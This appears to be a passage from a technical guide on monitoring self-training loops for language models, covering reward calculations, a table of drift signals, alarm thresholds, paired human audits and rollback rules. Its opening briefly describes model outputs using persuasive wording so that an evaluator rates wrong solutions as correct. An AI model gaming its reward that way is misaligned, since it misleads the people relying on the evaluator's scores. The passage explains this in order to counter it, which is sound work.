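The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few labels had such a large effect. Suppose persuasive wording in a wrong solution raises the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99%, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. On a prompt where the evaluator has the true answer, that solution might get a probability of 0.1%, while a correct one gets 99%. The difference lowers the reward by about 6.9. With true answers on 10% of prompts, the average loss from persuasion (0.69) far exceeds the average gain (0.09). With true answers on 1%, the loss (0.07) and the gain (0.09) nearly balance. Majority-vote rewards are only 0 or 1, so a majority-vote loop would probably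 need true answers on a larger share of prompts.

For a loop with 10,000 training prompts, 1% is 100 labels and 10% is 1,000, about as many as several audits would take. Labels used in training provide information the loop can't generate itself, while an audit only helps choose among models the loop has already produced. But a team that uses all its labels in training can't tell whether they helped. Rentschler and Roberts could tell only because they had the true answer to every problem.

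It makes sense to pay for audits first and then reuse their labels for training. Each audit needs fresh questions, so the loop can train on questions from past audits if the judges recorded the right answers.

### What each signal adds

| Signal | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired audit on fresh questions | A real fall in accuracy | Falls too small for the sample | Human judgments |
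| Length, truncation, repetition and turn counts | Broken output and sudden changes in behaviour | Plausible wrong answers | Almost nothing |
| Entropy and answer diversity | Narrowing | Whether the favoured answers are right | Several samples per prompt |
| Mean confidence | Rising certainty | Whether accuracy rose too | One labelled calibration |
| Consistency checks | Contradictions between versions of a question | Mistakes repeated in every version | Writing and checking the versions |
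| Disagreement with a reference model | New errors that the two models don't share | Shared errors | Running a second model |
| Effective rank | Severe collapse of activations | Wrong answers, and some real damage | Access to activations |
| Drift tests on generated questions | Changes in the mix of questions | Worse answers to unchanged questions | Running a frozen model |
| Learnable information gain | Rounds that repeat earlier text | Whether new text is correct | About 2% more computation for an 8-billion-parameter model |

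Entropy, diversity and confidence all respond to the same narrowing of the model's outputs, so alarms from all three are not independent evidence. It is better to combine signals that respond to different problems.

### A combined protocol

As an example, suppose a loop trains on short-answer mathematics problems for ten rounds. Before the first round, the team sets aside about 2,500 unlabelled questions for audits and another 200 for monitoring, and keeps near copies of both sets out of training. It also writes down the alarm thresholds, audit schedule and rollback rule, so that nobody can change them later to keep a checkpoint they prefer.

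After every round, the team saves the checkpoint and samples eight solutions to each monitoring question. Any of these changes since the last audit, or since the start if there hasn't been one, triggers an alarm:

- average solution length rises or falls by half;
- the share of truncated solutions rises by 10 percentage points;
- the most common final answer across all the questions becomes 5 points more common;
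- disagreement with the reference model rises by 5 points.

If the loop writes its own questions, low information gain for two rounds in a row is a fifth alarm. These thresholds are starting points that nobody has tested together, and the team should raise any that a frozen control often exceeds. If each of the five alarms goes off by chance in 1% of rounds, at most 5% of rounds will trigger a needless audit. Falling entropy and rising confidence aren't alarms because healthy loops produce both, but they can help the team choose extra questions to label.

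The team schedules paired audits after rounds 3, 6 and 10 even if no alarm goes off, because a model can converge on plausible wrong answers without triggering an alarm. The team reserves three more audits for alarms, and a fourth alarm brings the next scheduled audit forward. Using alarms to time an audit doesn't bias its result, because the audit questions are fresh.

If the six audits have a combined 5% chance of a false alarm, each needs about 420 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall when 10% of scores flip. If the two checkpoints' answers differ on 15% of the questions, people judge about 63 questions per audit. In the scheduled audits, they also judge 60 of the answers on which the checkpoints agree, to look for errors that both make. The whole run requires at most about 560 judgments.

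Each audit compares the current checkpoint with a *fallback checkpoint*, which is the starting model at first.

| Audit result | Action |
|---|---|
| Current checkpoint clearly better | It becomes the fallback, and training continues |
| No clear difference | The fallback stays the same, and training stops after two such results in a row |
| Current checkpoint clearly worse | Training stops, and the team restores the fallback and discards the data generated since |

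The test for improvement needs its own 5% allowance, divided among the audits in the same way. Replacing the fallback only after a clear improvement prevents small, undetected declines from adding up.

The team shouldn't simply restore the checkpoint that scored highest. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 60 training runs on mathematics problems with known answers. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 labelled questions gained 0.01 points (± about 0.3) over keeping the last one. Choosing by validation loss was 0.7 points worse than keeping the last one. These runs hadn't collapsed, so there was little to gain. In the six self-improvement runs above, the last checkpoint was about 8 points below the best, so a rollback would have been worthwhile.

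Chang and colleagues also tested a label-free rule that keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answers across all checkpoints. In their runs, it selected checkpoints about as well as labelled accuracy did, but it would be risky in a self-training loop. If accuracy peaks in round 4 of 15, the errors shared by the 11 later checkpoints can become the most common answers, and the rule would then favour a degraded checkpoint.

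After a rollback, repeating the run with the same settings would probably cause the same decline. The team could instead train for fewer rounds, keep the pseudo-labels fixed, or add the questions people have already judged to the training set as labelled prompts.
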